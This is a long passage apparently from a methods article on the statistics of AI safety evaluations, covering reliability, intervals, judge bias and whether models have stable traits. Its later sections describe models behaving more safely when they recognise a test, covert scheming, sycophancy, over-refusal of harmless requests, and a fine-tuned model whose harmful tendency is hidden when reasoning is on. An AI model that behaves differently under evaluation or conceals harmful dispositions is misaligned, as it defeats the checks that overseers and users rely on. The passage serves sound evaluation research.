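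Sampling several answers to one prompt creates groups in the same way. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This implies a rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the total number of such responses, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive one.

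Similarly, if an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the model's last reply, they count as one attempt. A second attempt requires another tester to start again without knowing what worked the first time.

### Correlating safety scores with other properties

An evaluator might ask whether larger models deceive users more, or whether models that flatter users also deceive them. Each model then provides a single point, and noise in its scores weakens the correlation. In symbols, the attenuation formula described earlier in words is

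observed correlation = true correlation × √(ICC₁ × ICC₂)

where the two ICCs are the reliabilities of the two measures. For 80% power, the number of models or people needed is approximately

N = 3 + (2.80 / atanh r)²

where r is the observed correlation and atanh r is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

Elliott and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the average ICC of 0.397 from their imaging meta-analysis. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between brain activity and behaviour would require more than 214 people, and detecting one of 0.1 would require about 2,000. Imaging studies had a median sample size of 28.5. These calculations assume that researchers measure behaviour without error. If the behavioural measure had a reliability of 0.6, the number of people needed to detect the 0.3 correlation would rise to about 364.

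The table applies the formula to models, assuming that the other property, such as model size, has no measurement error.

| Reliability of the safety score | Models needed, true correlation 0.5 | Models needed, true correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 85 |
| 0.8 | 37 | 107 |
| 0.397 | 77 | 217 |
| 0.2 | 155 | 434 |
| 1/17 (individual effects in the twelve-model example) | 531 | 1,480 |

With twelve models, the observed correlation has to be about 0.73 to give 80% power. If the safety score has a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.71 on average. More runs could raise the reliability enough to solve this, but detecting a true correlation of 0.3 takes 85 models even without noise, so no number of runs would make twelve models enough. The formula also assumes that the models are independent, so a study of related models would need even more of them.

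A small panel can also exaggerate the correlations it detects. With twelve models, only correlations stronger than about 0.58 are significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the scores have no noise, the evaluator has about a 15% chance of a significant result, and any significant positive correlation will be at least about 1.9 times the true value. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* notes that unreliable measures shrink correlations, while selective reporting from small samples inflates them. A published correlation from a small panel could therefore be too high or too low.

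Noise affects comparisons between two kinds of model, such as those with and without open weights, in the same way. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows that the observed difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, is the true difference multiplied by the square root of the reliability (√ICC). If the groups truly differ by 0.8 standard deviations, an evaluator would need about 49 models in total with perfect measurement, but 124 with a reliability of 0.397. An evaluator who knows each model's size should use it directly, because sorting the models into "large" and "small" discards information and so requires even more models.

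### Intervals for small sets of prompts

The usual 95% interval for a rate is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this interval on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

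Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates evenly from between 0% and 100%. The usual interval can be much worse for safety scores, which are often near 0%. If the true rate of unsafe answers is 1% and the evaluator uses 100 prompts, there is a 37% chance of seeing no unsafe answers. In that case the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. The usual interval therefore contains the true rate at most 63% of the time.

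Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every rate that a significance test would not reject given the observed data. The test calculates the standard error from the rate being tested instead of from the observed rate.

| Unsafe answers out of 50 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
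|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| 5 | 1.7% to 18.3% | 4.3% to 21.4% |

The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely and updates it with the results. For 0 out of 50, it runs from 0.05% to 7.0%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues found that when questions come in related groups, the usual interval is unreliable in small samples even after the standard correction for grouping. They favour Bayesian methods in this case because they make it easier to include the groups in the statistical model.

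Another popular method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the evaluator's own results and measures how much the average varies. When all 50 answers are safe, every new sample also contains 50 safe answers, so the bootstrap shows no variation. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compares methods in simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals at this size. Arawjo's software, evalstats, selects a method based on the data type and sample size. It favours comparisons on the same items and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

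No method works best at every sample size. Arawjo reports that one Bayesian method for paired pass-or-fail results, designed for small samples, performs worse beyond about 125 items. An evaluator should therefore check that a method suits both the number of prompts and the rate of unsafe answers.

### Sharing information between models

An evaluator with several small sets of results can also analyse them together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models, which it recommends especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The statistical model expresses the log-odds that an answer succeeds as a sum of effects, such as those of the AI model, the subject area and the prompt. Like the hierarchical models for the Stroop data, it pulls noisy estimates towards the group average, which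 statisticians call partial pooling.

Suppose the true rates of unsafe answers in a panel of models average 5%, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. A new model gives 3 unsafe answers to 20 prompts, or 15%. A simple version of partial pooling treats the panel as another 40 prompts with 2 unsafe answers, which gives an estimate of 5/60, or 8.3%. If the model gave 30 unsafe answers to 200 prompts, also 15%, the estimate would be 32/240, or 13.3%, because the model's own results would outweigh the panel's.

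Partial pooling reduces the typical error across a panel of models, but it can understate the risk from one unusually dangerous model by pulling its estimate towards those of safer ones. For a decision about a single model, the evaluator should therefore also report the rate and interval estimated from that model's data alone. With only a few models, the pooled result depends heavily on the assumed spread of their true rates, because the data provide little information about that spread. Repeating the analysis with several plausible assumptions shows how much the result changes.

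*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with a version of the bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related results. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical models' estimates of how reasoning affected agents' performance shifted about a quarter as much as the bootstrap's. This supports using hierarchical models when data are scarce, although a stable estimate can still be wrong if the assumptions behind it are. Arawjo is more cautious and considers models of this general kind hard to fit to data from small evaluations.

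With few prompts, two models' intervals can overlap completely even if their true rates differ. For example, two models that each give 1 unsafe answer to 20 prompts have identical Wilson intervals, from about 1% to 24%, but one could have a true rate of 2% and the other 15%. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest that evaluators can infer equivalence from complete overlap, which would be a mistake with so few prompts. To claim that two models are equivalent, an evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and show that the interval for the difference between their rates excludes anything larger.

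### Correcting for the judge

None of these intervals accounts for bias in the judge. If a judge is harsher on one model's style of answer, the evaluator may find a statistically significant difference between two equally safe models. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false positives was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. This is probably because such a judge adds little noise, so even a slight bias becomes significant.

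Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human verdicts to correct the judge's verdicts. In the simplest version, the evaluator takes the judge's average score on all answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the human-checked answers. Suppose a judge marks 12% of 400 answers as unsafe. In a random sample of 50, the judge marks 7 as unsafe and people mark 5, so the judge's rate is 4 points too high and the corrected estimate is 8%. The confidence interval also has to include the uncertainty from the 50 human verdicts, which can make it much wider than an interval based on the judge's scores alone. To compare two models, the evaluator needs human verdicts on answers from both, because the judge may be biased differently for each.

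## Testing whether a repeatable profile is a trait

With enough prompts, runs and judges, an evaluator may find that one model flatters users more than most other models do in every run. The model may flatter people in general, or only on this benchmark. Psychologists call a tendency a trait if it lasts over time and appears in many situations. A model's score is trait-like if the model keeps its rank among the tested models across reruns, new or reworded prompts, and different settings.

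### Seven tests, from easy to hard

| What the evaluator changes | What a stable ranking supports |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the models answer the same prompts again | The scores describe the models' answers to these prompts, not chance |
| The prompts, with new ones of the same kind | The scores extend to other prompts of that kind |
| The wording, but not the meaning | The scores depend on what the prompts ask, not on one author's phrasing |
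| The order of the answer options or the direction of the question | The scores do not come from a preference for certain positions or for agreeing |
| The benchmark, but not the behaviour it measures | The scores describe the behaviour, not one benchmark's version of it |
| The setting, for example an agent with tools instead of a chat | Scores from the chat help to predict behaviour in that setting |
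| The model version | The old version's scores are some guide to the new version |

The order is approximate, and some tests do not apply to every evaluation. For example, free-text prompts have no answer options to reorder. If the ranking changes after a model update, the old version may still have had a stable tendency, because the new version is a different model.

In each test, the evaluator correlates the models' scores before and after the change. Noise lowers this correlation, so the evaluator should first correct it with the attenuation formula. Suppose two sycophancy benchmarks correlate at 0.40 across a panel. If their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the estimated correlation between true scores is 0.40/√(0.9 × 0.7), or 0.50, and more runs would not make the two rankings agree. If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.89, and noise may explain most of the disagreement.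 With only twelve models, the 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.23 to 0.79, so a small panel can rarely show whether noise explains the disagreement.

A shift that affects all models equally does not count against a trait, because the ranking stays the same.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Much of the evidence for stable profiles comes from questionnaires. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires totalling 157 questions, on subjects such as personality, moral values and sadistic impulses. Each model completed the set five times in English and five times in Chinese, with every question in a new conversation.

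The researchers then trained classifiers on four of the five runs and used them to identify the model behind each profile in the remaining run. Classifiers that used the chosen answers were right about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The best accuracy across languages was 78% when training in English and testing in Chinese, and 73% when training in Chinese and testing in English. Each model therefore has a recognisable pattern of answers, and much of it remains after translation, which changes the wording more than a paraphrase does.

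Matching does not reveal what the pattern consists of. A model that always chose the middle option would be easy to recognise, but its answers would say nothing about its morals. The classifiers could even identify 67% to 78% of the profiles from the unanswered questions alone. (A question counted as unanswered if five attempts produced no valid option. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38% of the questions unanswered, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite left 2%.)

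Shao and colleagues also report high ICCs for most models. As with the GAIA figures, the objects of measurement were the questions, so these values do not show that the questionnaires can distinguish between models. Their analysis of variance, which is more relevant to that question, found differences between models on 19 of the 20 scales.

The study's rewording test changed the instructions but not the questions. Scores changed little for the two GPT-5.4 models and more for some others. The researchers ran the reworded version about two months after the original, so updates to the models could have contributed to any differences.

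### Self-descriptions and behaviour

A model may describe itself consistently without behaving as it says. Earlier studies found this mismatch, but they used questionnaires written for humans, so it might have come from asking a language model about parties and moods. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers.

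Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times at temperature 1.0. The answers formed five scales, and the models' scores on each correlated at 0.965 or more across runs. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to open-ended prompts from the same models. A total of 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers for the same five qualities, and three model judges rated all of them.

| Scale | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges' ratings |
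|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays within the request, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses ambiguous requests, is cautious) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (gives original, confident opinions) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings averaged 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings explains little of the mismatch. Guardedness, the scale closest to safety, had the most reliable human ratings, at 0.62. Correcting for noise only moves its correlation from −0.14 to −0.18. People could see that some models were more cautious than others, but the models' descriptions of their own caution did not match people's ratings.

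An evaluator who checks a questionnaire only against model judges may wrongly conclude that it is valid. For responsiveness, self-descriptions on the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings.

These results rest on 25 models and 20 open-ended prompts, and Contreras acknowledges that the prompts may have brought out some of the behaviours only weakly. Self-descriptions also depended on the question format, despite a cross-run correlation of 0.965. The models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on multiple-choice scenarios about the same behaviours, with an average correlation of −0.067.

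More specific questions can predict behaviour better, at least within one conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in a particular task, then had them do it. For sycophancy, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.47 when the questions and task were in the same conversation, but at −0.07 when they were in separate ones. For honesty, measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, the correlation between attitude and behaviour fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

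The sycophancy result suggests that the model was responding to its own earlier answers, which were still in its context. If a safety questionnaire is given in the same conversation as the behaviour it is supposed to predict, it may therefore seem much more accurate than it would be in normal use.

### The forward-reverse test

A stable questionnaire score can come from response bias instead of a trait. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how often this happens by giving 56 models 29 scales and tasks on personality and attitudes to risk, and comparing the results with those of large human samples.

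Their method relies on pairs of opposites. Someone prone to anxiety should agree with "I worry about things", a forward question, and disagree with "I keep my cool", a reverse question. A respondent who tends to agree with everything will agree with both. On a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3,

average answer to forward questions = trait + bias

average answer to reverse questions = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

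Solving the two equations gives

trait = midpoint + (forward average − reverse average)/2

bias = (forward average + reverse average)/2 − midpoint

Suppose a person averages 4.2 on the forward questions and 1.8 on the reverse ones. Their estimated trait score is 3 + 1.2, or 4.2, and their bias is 0. A model that averages 4.2 and 3.8 has an estimated trait score of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0. A questionnaire with only forward questions would score both at 4.2, and would probably do so again on a retest.

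The evaluator can also estimate how much of the variation across a whole panel comes from bias. If models differ only in bias, those with high forward averages also have high reverse averages, and the two correlate at 1. If they differ only in the trait, the correlation is −1. In between, the correlation ρ equals the bias variance minus the trait variance, divided by their sum, when there are enough questions for noise to be negligible. Rearranging gives

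share of variance due to bias = (1 + ρ)/2

For neuroticism (anxiety and related feelings), ρ was 0.68 among the models and −0.82 among 20,993 people, so the bias share was 84% for the models and 9% for the people. Across five personality traits, the share ranged from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people.

High internal consistency, meaning that answers to different questions on a scale correlate strongly, did not show that the scale measured a trait. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was 0.85 to 0.96 for the models on scales with few or no reverse questions, but around zero or below on balanced scales. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the average correlation between answers tended to fall as the proportion of reverse questions rose, with a correlation of −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. Biases were also stable within a model, especially across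 similar questionnaires, so repeating the questions would not reveal them.

This may explain the recognisable profiles that Shao and colleagues found. Their classifiers used answers to individual questions, and a stable preference for high numbers would help identify a model just as well as a stable trait would.

Like reliability, the figure of 81% to 90% depends on which models are tested. If the bias variance is 0.04 and the trait variance is 0.01, for example, bias accounts for 80% of the total. Adding models with very different personalities could raise the trait variance to 0.16 and lower bias's share to 20%, even if every model's bias stayed the same. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and five of those gave the same answer to every personality question. Without these five, the correlations imply a share of 78% to 87%. The ten proprietary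 models had less bias on average than the open ones (0.23 compared with 0.48, where the average person had 0.09), but ten models are too few to estimate the share for them separately.

### From questionnaires to safety behaviour

Meyer and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, in their default state, on questions written for humans. They did not test compliance with harmful requests, deception or sycophancy, so their percentages are not estimates for any safety benchmark. How far the problem carries over to such benchmarks depends mainly on the form of the answers.

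Benchmarks with fixed options are the most vulnerable to position bias. The study tested models on choice tasks as well as questionnaires, and their apparent consistency disappeared in the choice tasks too when the risky lottery was option A in some questions and option B in others. A multiple-choice sycophancy benchmark can use the same design. The evaluator asks each question once with a user who favours a claim and once with a user who opposes it, and puts the answer that agrees with the user first in half the cases. A sycophantic model changes its answer to suit the user, while a model with a position bias keeps choosing the same letter.

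Models can't favor a letter when they answer in free text, but their scores can still mix a tendency to refuse harmful requests specifically with a tendency to refuse in general. A set of harmful requests is like a questionnaire with only forward questions, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, can serve as the reverse questions. Suppose model A refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 40% of the harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and 5%. Half the difference between the two rates measures how well a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. It is 27.5 points for A and 42.5 for B, so A's higher refusal rate on harmful requests comes from refusing more in general.

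This general tendency to refuse requests differs from a preference for the letter B because users experience it directly. It could be a trait in its own right, and model A does comply with fewer harmful requests. The evaluator can use the harmless requests to determine which tendency the score reflects.

Changing from multiple choice to free text can also change safety scores a lot. In one part of Gringras's scaffolding study, models scored 19.6 points safer on sycophancy and 4.8 points safer on a social bias benchmark when they answered the same questions in their own words. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, they scored 9.2 points lower. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judged the free-text ones, so the differences may come partly from the scoring.

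### Rewording and reasoning

Few studies have reworded alignment evaluations systematically. In July 2026, participants in a research training programme spent five days testing 26 variations of each prompt, including typos, changes of tone and hypothetical framing, on 14 models. The three evaluations covered honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. Most effects differed between models and evaluations, although hypothetical framing fairly consistently made models more sycophantic. On the sycophancy evaluation, rewording the prompts changed almost every model's score more than rerunning the original prompts did. The pattern was less clear for honesty and persuasion.

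The participants used only two or three original prompts per evaluation. With two prompts and four answers to each variation, a model's honesty score for one variation was based on eight yes-or-no verdicts, so its standard error could be up to 18 percentage points. The results suggest that wording can matter, but they can't show whether the models would keep their ranking across many reworded prompts.

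A better design uses many questions with several wordings each. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions on whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, each worded six ways. Kaplan counted the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as the independent units. Before looking for changes between versions of a model, he compared each version with itself. Across 40 such comparisons, two sets of answers from the same version typically differed by about 3 points in either direction, with a mean signed difference of 0.6 points.

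Kaplan then fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice. For one version, 75% of the advice was subtly harmful. Another was trained on correct advice. With reasoning on, the first version gave acceptable answers to the questions about resources and influence 1.2 percentage points less often than the second, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. On new medical questions, the first version gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without it, using the same weights.

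An evaluator who tested only the default setting could have repeated and reworded the questions many times without finding the problem. Kaplan interprets the result as a change in the model's underlying disposition that reasoning kept from showing in its answers. Another reading is that switching reasoning on or off gives two configurations with different tendencies. Either way, an operator who switches reasoning off to save money cannot rely on a safety score measured with it on.

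### Other benchmarks and scaffolds

Gringras's study has also become evidence in the dispute over whether models have a general safety trait. The post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, about an earlier version of the study, gave the combined safety score a generalizability coefficient of 0.000 and concluded that no composite of these benchmarks had any reliability. But the 95% interval extended to 0.752, so the data were also compatible with a fairly reliable score and could not rule out a common trait.

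The coefficient of 0.251 given earlier comes from the October revision of the paper, which leaves out some of the original data. Gringras also reports 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with a method that can include a model with missing results. The intervals around these estimates all start at 0 and end between 0.87 and 0.89. The main estimate uses only five models, and changing which data it includes barely changes this uncertainty.

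The four benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests and sycophancy. A low coefficient would show that a model's standing on one does little to predict its standing on the others, which is consistent with other researchers' finding that safety benchmarks measure partly separate dimensions. Models could still have stable tendencies even if the coefficient were 0. To test whether sycophancy alone is trait-like, an evaluator needs at least two sycophancy benchmarks.

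The study is more informative about changes of setting. With direct prompting, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided sycophancy in 49.0% of its answers and Llama 4 in 11.0%. With the scaffold that splits questions into parts, the figures were 32.2% and 29.8%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 38 points to 2.4. Some models were much steadier than others, with the gap between a model's best and worst setup, averaged over the benchmarks, at 6.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 27.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

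Some of these changes arose because the scaffold changed the question. In a sample of 150 cases, 75 inputs to the splitting step contained marked answer options, but no more than five inputs did at each later call position. In those later calls, the model was often answering an open-ended question instead of choosing from a list. An evaluator should read the text the model received before concluding that it behaves differently as an agent.

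There is less evidence on later versions. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same both times, but they found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests take place in evaluations, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests when it takes them for tests and 20% when it does not. If it recognises 90% of the evaluator's prompts as tests and mistakes 10% of users' harmful requests for tests, it will comply with about 3.8% of harmful requests in every run of the evaluation, but 18.2% in use.

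Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation awareness developed partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document about an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

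The simplest check is to count how often a model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a model called Beam, compares this rate in safety evaluations and in ordinary use. The rates were similar except on a jailbreak evaluation. According to the report, a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of the six models to separate test prompts from ordinary prompts better than chance. This does not prove that the models acted on the difference.

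Telling a model that it is in real use may not fully convince it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models still put the probability of being in an evaluation at 15% to 55% when the system prompt described a real deployment.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test. Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that such mentions have little effect. A correlation cannot settle this, because the prompts that look most like tests may also be the easiest to refuse. Experiments that edit a model's reasoning provide stronger evidence. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), adding thoughts about being tested can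 reduce a model's covert actions in evaluations of scheming, and removing such thoughts can increase those actions.

An evaluator can also compare prompts that look like tests with more natural ones. Kaplan had two model judges rate how test-like each question seemed, and found that the effect of harmful training was no smaller on the most test-like questions. He did not rule out that looking like a test affected the results, since all his questions were recognisably artificial. A stronger check would be to compare models on real user requests, with the users' permission, and see whether the models rank in the same order as in the evaluation.

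### Traits or responses to context

Some researchers think "trait" is the wrong concept, given results like these. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the link between a model's self-reports and its behaviour depends on context, and that evaluators should not treat that link as a lasting trait. On this view, averaging over settings hides how the setting changes a model's behaviour, which is the most important fact about the model.

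Part of the evidence is a comparison of each model's behaviour with and without the questionnaire earlier in the same conversation. Across about 54 combinations of settings and instructions per model, the correlation between the two conditions averaged 0.98 for implicit bias (a tendency to associate social groups with stereotypes), 0.45 for honesty, 0.41 for risk-taking in a card game and −0.02 for sycophancy. For some models, the sycophancy correlation was close to −1.

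These figures show that sycophancy depends heavily on what came earlier in the conversation. They do not show that models change rank, because the objects of measurement are combinations of settings within one model. One model could flatter more than another in every situation even if both reacted strongly to the questionnaire. The very high figure for implicit bias suggests that whether a repeatable result reflects a trait depends on the behaviour, so an evaluator would have to test each measure in a profile separately.

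Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding too early that language models have no dispositions, since the scales they used may simply be unsuitable for these models. They point to newer methods that infer tendencies from behaviour across many systematically varied prompts, instead of asking models to describe themselves.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that broad traits only weakly predict behaviour in particular situations. He and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that people differ in stable patterns of response to situations. One child may become aggressive when adults give warnings but not when other children tease, while another does the opposite, and each child repeats their pattern when the same situations recur.

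Language models could have patterns of this kind. To test how reliable they are, an evaluator would measure how much each model's score changes from one setting to another, subtract the panel's average change, and repeat the measurement with new prompts. For example, the scaffold that split questions made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. If the same opposite changes appeared on new questions, they would be stable facts about how these two models respond to that scaffold, even though neither model has a single level of sycophancy across settings.
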